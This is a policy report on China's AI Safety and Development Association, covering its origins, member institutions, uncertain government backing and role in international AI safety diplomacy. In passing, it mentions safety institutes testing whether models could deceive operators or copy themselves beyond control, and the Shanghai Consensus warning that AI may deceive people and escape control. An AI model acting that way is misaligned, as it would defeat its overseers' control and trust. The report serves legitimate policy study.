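# The China AI Safety and Development Association: its role in diplomacy and its authority over Chinese AI developers

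## AI safety institutes and the founding of the Chinese association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks. It launched in February 2025 at an international AI summit in Paris, and its leaders present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries have founded since 2023. It mainly represents China in talks with those institutes. It is harder to establish whether it also has any authority over companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which build China's most capable models, because little public information is available. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews for the first long study of the association, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, and noted how little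 had been published about it.

### The first institutes

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies, tests or sets standards for the risks of advanced AI. The first two date from the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out three functions for the British body. It would run evaluations, which are structured tests for potentially harmful capabilities in advanced models. It would also carry out basic safety research, including research on how to improve these tests, and pass information between officials, companies, academics and foreign governments on a voluntary basis.

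Officials planned to test whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or obtain a weapon, whether its safeguards could withstand deliberate attack, and whether it could deceive its operators or copy itself beyond their control. They also planned to study social harms such as manipulation and bias. The institute would test models before and after release, according to the UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Ministers argued that companies were doing most of this testing on their own products, that outsiders could not verify the results, and that tests involving national security required secret knowledge only a state has.

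The American institute focused more on standards. *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), a U.S. Department of Commerce press release, announced that it would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its tasks were to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, to give researchers places to run tests, and to work with similar institutes in "ally and partner nations", which did not include China.

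The British institute had no power over companies. Ministers wrote that it was not a regulator, would not designate any model as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The Chinese association could therefore lack all authority over developers and still be a safety institute in the British sense, but it would probably need people who test models.

Of the two original bodies, the British one is now called the AI Security Institute. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October 2026.

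### One word for safety and security

Chinese official texts on AI safety use the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, gives the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity as examples, since both contain the word. The intended sense is clear enough at an AI safety summit but often unclear in a party document, so translators have to choose. When the Communist Party's leaders promised new oversight of AI in July 2024, translators rendered the same Chinese phrase in two ways. Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) said the leaders would set up an "AI security supervision system", while Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, a post for the newsletter ChinaTalk,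 quoted a translation about ensuring "the safety of artificial intelligence".

The choice affects what readers think the promise covers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already required providers to carry out *anquan* assessments, but Singer and colleagues point out that these mainly checked for politically sensitive content. Passing one is not evidence that a model would refuse to help make a nerve agent. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI governance from a think tank under the industry ministry, uses *anquan* for AI safety, network security and data security in a single sentence. The risks listed around the word are usually the best guide to its meaning. When officials write about biological weapons or loss of human control, they are discussing the same subject as the foreign institutes, which is probably not the case when they write about leaked data and rumours.

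*Anquan* is also often paired with "development". DigiChina describes the balance between the two as one of the core messages of Xi Jinping, China's leader. In the Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*) of October 2023, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs urged states to give development and *anquan* equal weight. The association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, uses the same pairing and literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety first and replaces "Network" with "Association". Singer and colleagues suspect that the founders chose the order to suit each audience, which is plausible, though no founder has explained it.

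### Who governs AI in China

Several state bodies share responsibility for AI, all under Communist Party leadership. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the rules on generative AI and is the country's most powerful AI regulator. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the technology industry and has its own research institutes, two of which belong to the association. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and coordinates economic policy. The Ministry of Science and Technology has published ethical norms for AI, and one of its vice ministers led China's delegation to Bletchley.

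TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, turns policy into technical requirements that engineers can follow. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a review by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, places TC260 within the official national standards body. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) describes it as working under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In practice, it works out the details of the CAC's decisions.

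### From scientists' warnings to the Third Plenum

Some Chinese scientists worried about catastrophic AI risk well before any of these bodies took it up. Singer and colleagues trace the concern to the late 2010s and find that it first had a real effect on policy in 2021, when the science ministry published norms that included a call to keep AI under human control at all times. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chaired the committee that wrote them. In May 2023 several Chinese academics and industry figures, including Professor Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That October, prominent Chinese scientists joined Western colleagues in an open letter from Oxford calling for coordinated action on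 AI safety. The government was still mostly concerned with what chatbots might say about politics, and increasingly with growth.

Weeks later, China joined the United States, the European Union and others in signing the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety.

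On the second day a smaller group met to discuss government testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China is not on the list. Britain presented its new institute as its contribution to the group's work. China had therefore signed the general declaration but was not part of the arrangement from which the institutes grew. In May 2024, at the next summit in Seoul, a group of governments committed to building a network of safety institutes, and China was again not among them.

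The idea of a Chinese institute came up publicly the following month, during a panel of Chinese and foreign speakers on AI safety at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory. Remarks by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, prompted several of the Chinese panellists to speak warmly of China having its own institute. Singer and colleagues found no earlier sign that China might set one up.

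The Third Plenum, a full meeting of the party's Central Committee, followed in July 2024. The third plenum in each five-year cycle has traditionally dealt with economic reform. According to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024), the committee adopted its decision on 18 July and published it on 21 July. The decision runs to some 50 pages and contains 300 reform measures, with a deadline of 2029. It mentions AI four times, once in a passage on cybersecurity that commits the party to establishing an AI *anquan* supervision system (人工智能安全监管制度).

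Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the clearest sign so far that concerns about AI safety had reached China's top leaders and that the leaders meant to act on them. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows AI safety in China, noted in *AI Policy in China* that the party had grouped AI safety with biological security and natural disasters as a matter of public safety and national security.

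The leaders did not specify which AI risks they meant. Singer and colleagues found that the official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". They also found an article in the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, in which a senior official from Jiangsu Province asked for research on frontier safety technology and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. The article shows that reading the decision as covering catastrophic risks was acceptable in the party's own newspaper, though one provincial official's reading doesn't settle what the Central Committee meant.

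### Rival bids and an absence in San Francisco

Over the following months, several groups seem to have competed to become China's institute. Singer and colleagues report rumours, arguments over who should lead the body and what form it should take, and various websites presented as those of a Chinese institute. A Shanghai group with a suitable name had launched in July. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) followed in September, with Zeng as director. It was a local body that lists the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology as its supervisor. But Zeng was also active internationally, and signed *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (Zeng, 2024) as both the institute's director and a member of the United Nations advisory body on AI.

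Zeng had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. At the United Nations in September, he showed a slide that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. The association uses that name in Chinese today. DigiChina found a website with the same Chinese name, which the Internet Archive first captured that same month. The site had a slightly different English title and named no people or organisations. When the association appeared, its member list included Zeng's academic home, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but not Beijing-AISI. Public sources don't show whether the name passed from one project to another or a single project changed its line-up.

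Meanwhile the work of a safety institute was already going on in China, in pieces. Reviewing the field in late 2024, IAPS sorted Chinese organisations by the functions of the British and American institutes and picked out five as the most promising counterparts:

- CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, for evaluations
- Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research laboratory, for technical research and evaluations
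- TC260 for standards
- BAAI and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance for international cooperation

All but TC260, the committee that writes China's AI safety standards, later joined the association, either directly or through a parent university.

In November 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce convened the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. A few Chinese experts joined some sessions as individuals, but China was not a member. Concordia AI noted in its annual review, *AI Safety in China*, that the country still had no national AI safety institute at the end of the year.

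DigiChina reports that observers privately offered several explanations for China's delay in creating such a body. One was bureaucratic. China had no precedent for this kind of body, and its agencies may have been slow to agree. That explanation fits well with the rival bids and with the association's eventual form, a coalition in which no single contender won.

Others thought the organisers had kept China out because they wanted a club of like-minded countries. The guest list for the testing session at Bletchley and the American language about allies and partners both support this view. Kenya was a member despite having published no details of an institute, which suggests that lacking one did not in itself exclude a country. However, the organisers did let individual Chinese experts attend, which is evidence against this view.

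Another guess was that Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. This explanation is the hardest to check because it rests entirely on private motives. The explanations can also be true together, because agencies in no hurry to agree would have had even less reason to hurry if they expected no invitation. DigiChina concluded that the back story "remains unclear". No official Chinese explanation has appeared since, and Singer and colleagues describe the manoeuvring but, despite their interviews, do not explain the delay.

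### The launch in Paris

By early 2025, Canada, France and India had each divided the role of an AI safety institute among several existing organisations, so a network of institutions no longer seemed an unusual form for one. Just before the Paris AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February, DigiChina came across a new English-only website for the Chinese association, with many dead links and no named director. The official list of side events described the association as the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute.

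The launch took place at one of those side events, on 11 February. The organisers' account, the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), reports more than 60 experts, over 150 registrations and an online audience above 140,000. The association's English name was evidently not yet settled, since the account puts "Development" before "Safety" in the headline but reverses the order in the closing paragraph.

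Xue Lan, who chaired, introduced the association as China's equivalent of a safety institute, meant to represent China in dialogue with the other institutes. Andrew Yao, the Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, spoke about the growth of Chinese AI safety research and the need for cooperation. Shen Weixing, a Tsinghua law professor, said that attention to *anquan* should create good conditions for innovation and never be an excuse to sacrifice development. Tegmark, again on a panel with Chinese colleagues eight months after the Beijing conference, said powerful systems should have to pass rigorous safety evaluations before deployment, as medicines and nuclear plants do. According to the organisers' account, no Chinese speaker announced a testing programme for the association. The association did circulate a list of proposals for international cooperation.

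Xi Jinping sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to the Paris summit as his special representative, a more senior official than the vice minister who had attended the Bletchley summit. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed the association, and listed its domestic mandate and its capacity to test models among the open questions.

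### What became of the supervision system

In its Plenum decision, the Central Committee called for a *jianguan zhidu* (监管制度), a system of supervision and regulation, which implies a body with the power to inspect companies and impose requirements on them. The founders in Paris instead unveiled a network of research bodies for talking to foreigners. Singer and colleagues write that the decision did not necessarily imply a safety institute at all, though some people in the field took it as encouragement.

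Other Chinese bodies continued to work on supervision. In September 2024, five months before the Paris summit, TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists risks and countermeasures. The risks range from leaked state secrets to AI that seeks power and competes with humans for control. China Media Project considered the framework the first real indication of what the Plenum's system might look like, but closer to a roadmap or a wishlist than to binding law. The government added AI risks to its national emergency plan in February 2025. In April the Politburo, the party's top two dozen officials, held a study session on AI, and the official summary included technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* described this language as far more specific than the Plenum's.

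Binding duties have come more slowly. A later amendment to the Cybersecurity Law committed the state to better AI risk monitoring and oversight but, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, created no new obligations for developers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the CAC has preferred to work through TC260 and regular updates of its framework. In September 2026, Concordia AI was reporting on version 3.0.

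The association's leaders have claimed a different origin. When Xue Lan introduced the association in Paris, he said it existed to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, the foreign ministry's 2023 text. The organisers' account of the day does not mention the Plenum.

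## Who belongs to the association and what government backing means

Eight institutions founded the association, and all of them existed before it. DigiChina found their names on the association's website a few days before the Paris launch. They are of three kinds:

- Universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
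- State-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and Shanghai AI Laboratory
- Government think tanks: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the industry ministry

### What the members bring

Tsinghua matters most. The association's phone number and address are both at the university, as Singer and colleagues note. Many of the Chinese experts who have spoken publicly about catastrophic AI risk are also based there. Tsinghua has an institute for AI policy, an institute for computer science and a centre for international security that has long held talks on AI with American think tanks. It is also close to the state. Chinese academics often advise senior party leaders, and university presidents are usually party officials, so Tsinghua's research priorities rarely differ much from national ones.

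The other three academic members are less prominent. The Institute of Automation employs Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute helped organise the launch in Paris. Peking University sent experts to that event but has played little visible part in the association since. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 AI Frontiers commentary by the three researchers who wrote the Carnegie study, names seven leaders of the association and lists none of them as holding a post at Peking University.

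BAAI hosts much of Beijing's technical AI community, and IAPS found it closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings where Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings about AI. The United States put BAAI on a trade blacklist in March 2025, which makes it an awkward partner for Americans.

Shanghai AI Laboratory both builds and evaluates models. Before the association existed, IAPS noted that the laboratory wanted to do more work abroad, but IAPS found few examples of such work. Membership in the association gave the laboratory a ready-made way to do more.

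CAICT evaluates models, helps to write standards and has close ties to industry. It has worked on the subject since at least 2018, when, DigiChina notes, it published a framework for AI *anquan*, a word that covers both safety and security. Today's AI safety community had not yet taken shape. CAICT's idea of the field therefore predates the 2023 Bletchley summit and may differ from what British or American visitors mean by AI safety.

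### The puzzle of CCID

Singer and colleagues call CCID the most surprising member. It does research and provides technical services for the government, and it supports industry bodies. It describes itself as the lead coordinator of more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. It also offers testing services to the arms industry and helps develop products with both military and civilian origins. It has joined some unofficial international talks on the digital economy, but it has little connection to AI in particular and was a minor participant in international discussions of AI policy.

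Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may have been included to run the association's office work, as it seems to do for industry associations. Or it may be there to represent the "development" in the association's name and balance members who worry about safety.

The second explanation fits the later evidence somewhat better. If CCID were running the office, it would probably be the contact point, but Tsinghua is. CCID's head, Zhang Li, also took part in the association's session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, alongside the head of CAICT and several Turing Award winners, which a provider of support services would not need to do. Neither fact is conclusive, and CCID may have joined simply because the industry ministry wanted both of its institutes included.

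### No companies, and no Beijing institute

No company is among the founding members, not even DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu, which train some of China's most capable models. There is no public report of a company joining since. The most recent list of institutions is in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), an account by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance of a workshop that the association held in July 2026. It lists the same eight institutions, but as the association's founders, so it might omit any that joined later.

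Like other countries' safety institutes, the Chinese association has no companies as members. An institute that tests companies' products has good reason to exclude those companies. The British institute deals with developers through separate agreements. Because no companies belong to the Chinese association, membership gives it no power over them. Its only members that build models are state-backed laboratories and universities, whose interests in regulation may differ from a private company's.

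The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), one of the contenders in 2024, is also notably absent, but its director, Zeng, is one of the association's listed experts through his post at the Institute of Automation. Nobody has publicly explained this. The founders may have thought Beijing-AISI unsuitable for a national body because it answers to a city government, or they may have wanted Zeng without endorsing his institute's claim to be China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. BAAI also has strong local ties, though, which weakens the first explanation.

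Beijing-AISI has continued to operate separately. Zeng was still its dean in March 2026, when he chaired a meeting on a planned report about the risks of frontier AI, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese-led international organisation. More than 50 experts from around the world took part, in person or online. Beijing-AISI co-organised the programme, and the association does not appear in the published account. Foreigners who want to discuss frontier risk with Chinese experts can therefore still go through more than one organisation, even though the association presents itself as the national channel.

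### A network instead of an agency

China brought existing organisations together under a common name, whereas Britain and the United States created new government organisations for AI safety. Singer and colleagues argue that this spared the Chinese government from choosing among several institutions with a claim to the role. Choosing one would have disappointed the others and given a single body the leading voice on frontier AI. The coalition included all the main institutions except Beijing-AISI, and left the party free to decide later who should test models or write rules.

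*Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, a post on Geopolitechs, a newsletter about Chinese technology policy, describes the association less flatteringly, as a loose network and "not even a concrete organization". Its author attended several of the side events. On this view, the loose structure shows that no Chinese institution leads on AI safety and that the government either hadn't decided what it wanted or preferred to leave things as they were.

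The two readings agree on most of the facts but differ over how much planning lay behind them. The rival bids of 2024 fit both, because a government that deliberately keeps its options open looks much like an undecided one from outside. If Beijing later gave one member the money and powers to evaluate models, that would help show which reading is right. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI…*, a 2026 analysis, suggests that talks with Washington could force this kind of consolidation, and presents that as desirable. There is no public sign yet that it has happened.

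Singer and colleagues group the association with its Canadian, French and Indian counterparts, which are also networks. When France and India announced theirs in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. The Chinese founders, however, handed out a document in Paris calling for warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". In its concern with extreme risks, the association is closer to the original British institute than to the other networks.

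The association's members announced it themselves, at an event two of them had organised, and Chinese officials did not mention it publicly for five months. France and India, by contrast, presented their networks as national initiatives from the start.

### The people and their posts

The association has never publicly named a director. At launch, its website listed ten experts without describing their roles in it. Their other jobs are better documented and explain most of the influence people attribute to the association.

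Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He heads the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of AI at Tsinghua. The Yao Class, an undergraduate programme at the institute, has trained founders and researchers of some of China's leading AI start-ups, so he has personal links with industry that the association itself lacks. Xi Jinping has sent him a public letter praising his scientific work. Yao has used this standing to speak bluntly about the dangers of AI. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people and said humanity would "be eliminated" if it did nothing.

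Xue Lan has the closest ties to policymakers. He is the dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. According to Asia Society, he also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, which wrote the 2021 ethical norms, and China's foreign ministry relies heavily on his institute because the ministry has little technical expertise of its own. Xue also runs Schwarzman Scholars, a master's programme at Tsinghua in which about 80 percent of students come from outside China.

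Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and is honorary dean of Xue's institute. Her formal role in the association is unclear. Singer and colleagues found no mention of her on its website in June 2025. But she announced the association at a side event in Paris and in an article for the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, and AI Frontiers describes her as the association's main public spokesperson. She may have been the best person to explain it to foreigners.

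Two others come from outside Tsinghua and are closer to the technical work. Zhou Bowen is director and chief scientist of Shanghai AI Laboratory, where he oversees people who can evaluate a model. Wei Kai works at CAICT. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that both also hold senior posts in a working group of TC260, the national standards committee.

All of these people had access to officials or laboratories before February 2025 and would keep it if the association closed. Singer and colleagues expect the association to matter mainly by raising the standing of people and institutions that were already influential. If so, its effect will be hard to measure, because outsiders can't tell, for example, whether it changed the advice Xue gives the State Council on AI risk or how officials receive that advice. Asia Society adds that none of the network's experts has formal authority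 to negotiate for China.

### Staff, money and the website

When the association launched, Geopolitechs reported that it had no secretariat or executive body. Four months later, Singer and colleagues found no sign of dedicated staff, research teams or a budget. They thought the people from Tsinghua might form part of a secretariat if the association ever created one. AI Frontiers repeated in October 2025 that the association had no staff or budget of its own.

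For comparison, Singer and colleagues put the British institute's budget at £50 million a year, or about $68 million, and its full-time staff at more than 100. Those figures date from June 2025, and the institute may have grown since. The comparison is imperfect because the Chinese association's members employ many researchers and have their own funds. A Tsinghua professor who prepares a talk for the association, for example, is presumably paid by Tsinghua. But the association lacks people who answer to it alone and money it can spend without asking a member first.

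The website is equally modest. In October 2025 it still existed only in English. That is a strange choice for a body meant to guide Chinese companies or officials, but a natural one for a body meant to talk to foreigners. The site was still online on 1 April 2026, the date on which the compilers of MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American nonprofit that warns about superhuman AI, consulted its "About Us" page. (The memo gives the association's founding date as June 2025, which is four months too late.)

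Nothing published in 2026 shows a change in resources. Asia Society still describes the association as a network, not a government agency, but its account relies largely on the 2025 Carnegie study and so adds little independent evidence. A workshop in July 2026 is more informative. The association organised it with four co-hosts, three of them parts of Tsinghua. Yao gave the opening remarks, two of the three keynote speakers came from Tsinghua and the third from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Xue's institute published the account of the event. Seventeen months after its launch, the association could bring together more than 70 people from China and abroad, but it seems to have relied largely on Tsinghua's people to do so.

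### "Association" and "network"

The association's English name varied at first. The organisers' account of the launch used two word orders, and Fu's article called the association a "Network". The Chinese name has always included *wangluo* (网络), the word for network. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have chosen "Association" in English to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which China had not been able to join. By July 2026 Tsinghua was consistently using "China AI Safety and Development Association".

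The founders issued their Paris document in Chinese and English, with much the same proposals in each, so the reversed word order in the association's Chinese name does not show that it has separate programmes for foreign and domestic audiences.

The word "association" could mislead people more. In English, it suggests a body with a membership roll, officers and rules, and perhaps an official registration. The Chinese name uses "network", which suggests something looser and better matches what outsiders have been able to observe.

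### Four meanings of "government-backed"

Fu wrote in February 2025 that the association was "established with government support". The Institute for AI International Governance used almost the same words in its account of the launch. Singer and colleagues consider the claim credible but could not determine the association's relationship with the government.

Government support could mean legal status from the state, public money, an official task, or a public endorsement. The British institute has all four. It sits inside the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, is publicly funded, and carries out functions that ministers published in 2023. The prime minister announced its launch himself. The evidence for the Chinese association is much more uneven.

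The association's legal status is unknown. A government order founding it or an entry in an official register would settle the question, but neither is publicly known. DigiChina found no clear indication that the association was a government office, though it noted that some members are under ministries and that the state supervises all of them. That supervision is weak evidence of the association's status, since the state supervises Chinese universities and laboratories whether or not they are members.

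It is doubtful that the association is publicly funded. It appears to have no budget of its own, so the state has nothing to fund directly. The government does pay for much of its members' work, presumably including the hours their staff spend on the association. But the same could be said of any conference at Tsinghua, and it would be unreasonable to call each of those a government project.

There is better evidence that the association has an official task abroad. In Paris, Xue said that it would represent China in dialogue with foreign safety institutes, and Tsinghua's account of the 2026 workshop also describes it as representing China. These are the association's own statements about itself. Its place at the World AI Conference in July 2025, an event with strong political backing that Premier Li Qiang opened, is stronger evidence. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the association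 organised one of only two plenary sessions there, and that the executive vice mayor of Shanghai gave the opening speech. The conference's organisers are unlikely to have given the association this role if the government rejected its claim to speak for China. However, no public text sets out what the association may promise on China's behalf or to whom it reports, and none gives it a task at home.

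Public endorsement is the only element that a serving official has confirmed. At the same session, Huo Fupeng, who directs the Center for Innovation-Driven Development at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), said that several institutions had established the association "with the support of the government". Concordia AI calls this the first public confirmation by an official. Until then, the claim had come only from Fu, who had left government, and the association's organisers.

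Huo runs a centre at the commission, not the commission itself, and in the words Concordia AI quotes from his statement, he doesn't say which part of the government gave its support or what form the support took. His wording is also very close to what Fu and Tsinghua had used five months earlier, which might mean they were all using an agreed formula, or only that the phrase is common.

Huo's employer, the NDRC, may be the department behind the association. Singer and colleagues had raised that possibility a month before he spoke, ahead of more obvious candidates such as the internet regulator or the industry ministry. His appearance makes it more likely, though officials often speak at events that their departments do not sponsor. The NDRC is an economic planning body, and Asia Society describes its AI work as mainly concerned with data centres and industrial policy, with little attention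 to the safety of frontier models. If the NDRC does back the association, its support could help the association to be heard in economic policy, but would not bring the power that the internet regulator has over AI services.

At a minimum, "support" means permission. Eight prominent state-linked institutions would not have presented themselves in Paris as China's representatives without it, particularly with a vice premier attending the same summit. No one outside the government and the association knows whether any department also proposed the association, chose its members or told it what to say.

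## Speaking for China abroad

The association's leaders say that it represents China, which could mean three different jobs. The first is hosting foreign experts and introducing them to Chinese ones, which any large university can do by holding a conference. The second is exchanging technical work with other safety institutes, such as sharing test methods or testing the same model together. This requires results worth trading and a partner willing to trade. The third is negotiating for the Chinese state, so that when a representative accepts terms, the state has accepted them. This requires a mandate from the government.

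So far the association has mostly acted as a host. It has produced little as a technical partner, and there is no public sign that it has negotiated for the state.

### The six-point initiative

The association's fullest statement of what it wants from other countries is the list of proposals it circulated at its Paris launch. Singer and colleagues reprint the text in English and Chinese. The founders urged countries and institutions to:

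- build a global framework for AI safety, with the United Nations as the main place for consultation and safety institutes in an active role beside it
- cooperate against the misuse of AI, including disinformation and use by terrorists, extremists and organised crime
- agree on red lines and early warning thresholds for the most dangerous systems, and invest more in safety research
- share information on safety standards, regulation and research among laboratories, companies and governments
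- create international research networks, along with expert panels to identify and assess risks
- help developing countries to govern AI, partly by building infrastructure and platforms for safety testing

The third and most ambitious proposal concerns red lines and early warning thresholds. A red line is a limit that no system should cross. An early warning threshold is set lower, at the point where developers or governments should start taking precautions. For example, a red line might rule out any system that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and the matching threshold might be test results showing that a model has begun to get the difficult steps right. The founders gave no examples or numbers. They left it to scientists and governments to agree on the limits and didn't say who would check whether a system had crossed one.

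The founders' first proposal was that the international community should keep track of the most advanced systems and be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. This is a striking request from a Chinese group, because many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a model after that. In the same week, Fu Ying defended open models in her *South China Morning Post* article about the association. According to Singer and colleagues, she conceded that such models may be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes their problems easier to find. The two positions are compatible only if someone decides which models are dangerous before their developers release them, and the founders did not propose who should do this.

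The Chinese text of the third proposal is slightly weaker. It calls for early warning (预警) about systems that might bring catastrophic or existential risks, but omits the word "thresholds". A threshold is fixed in advance, so it is harder to dispute afterwards than a warning issued at an expert committee's discretion. The difference may just be loose translation. The red lines appear in both languages, and the fifth proposal is more concrete in Chinese than in English because its expert group would work on testing as well as assessment. So the founders do not seem to have systematically toned the document down for Chinese readers.

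China has traditionally preferred to discuss AI governance at the UN, where every state has a seat, but the safety institutes had developed within a much smaller group that did not include China. By making the UN the centre of consultation and giving the institutes the tasks of dialogue and sharing good practice, the founders could ask to join the smaller group without downgrading the UN. Singer and colleagues consider this willingness to work outside the UN significant. It was also a fairly safe offer, since the institutes would hold discussions and states would presumably make any binding decisions.

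In July 2025, the organisers of the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai released a Global AI Governance Action Plan that included some of these ideas. Its 13 proposals included shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, and a global system for sharing information on threats. Concordia AI noted that the plan came out under the conference's name, not the central government's, and that no government body had publicly taken responsibility for implementing it. Similar proposals had been circulating among safety researchers for some time, so the overlap with the Paris list does not prove that the association influenced the plan.

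### Two events in Shanghai

According to Concordia AI, the association's plenary session on 26 July 2025, the first day of that conference, was its first major publicised activity since Paris. The three-hour session was the first of the conference's main forums or plenaries to focus explicitly on safety. Speakers and panellists included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about the dangers of AI, and the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, David Patterson and Andrew Yao. An updated set of company safety commitments was also released at the session, where Huo Fupeng confirmed government support.

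In the most notable remarks, Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, called AI's rapid development a "double-edged sword" and warned that people could misuse advanced systems in the fields of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hinton and Bengio had been giving similar warnings for years, but CAICT, unlike them, can act on such warnings through its work on testing and standards. However, Yu's speech did not commit CAICT to test any model for these dangers.

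While the association hosted scientists and think-tank heads, the government held its own diplomatic meeting at the same conference. Ministers and other representatives from more than 30 countries and international organisations met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, and a vice minister of foreign affairs, Ma Zhaoxu. They talked mainly about development and the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI, according to Concordia AI.

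Some of the association's leaders also worked outside it that week. Yao, Xue Lan and Fu signed the "Shanghai Consensus", a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The signatories warned that future systems may deceive people and escape their control, and called for red lines that outsiders could verify. The association's founders had left the question of verification open in Paris. Before the conference, Yao and Hinton also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member.

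A year later, on 18 July 2026, the association held a closed-door workshop on frontier AI and critical infrastructure during the next World AI Conference. According to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, the 70-odd participants came from universities, think tanks, companies and research institutions. They included members of conference delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, along with science officials from foreign embassies. They discussed how to assess the risks of frontier models, how countries might recognise each other's safety standards, and what safety institutions should do.

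Yao opened the evening by dividing the risks of frontier AI into misuse, loss of control over long-running tasks, and "cognitive erosion", presumably meaning that people who rely on AI lose the habit of thinking for themselves. He argued that no country can make AI safe alone and that trust depends on open methods and tests that others can repeat. Other speakers presented Chinese methods for testing models.

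With embassy officials present, the workshop had a more diplomatic audience than most academic events. However, the institute named no foreign safety institute, foreign speaker or agreement in its account. Members of a national delegation to a large technology fair may be officials, business people or professors. Participants could have said more in private than the organisers published. On the available evidence, the evening still amounted to hosting foreign guests, though the choice of topics suggests that the association would like to move on to technical exchange.

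### Foreign institutes and their network

The obvious place for that exchange would be the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024 without China. At the first meeting, the members promised to share research findings, results of domestic tests, ways of interpreting tests and technical tools with one another "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considered what that phrase should mean for the two institutes, whose countries are home to leading AI companies. Her answer depends on whether a leak would damage the companies that supplied the information, and whether it would help a rival state or a criminal to build or misuse a powerful system.

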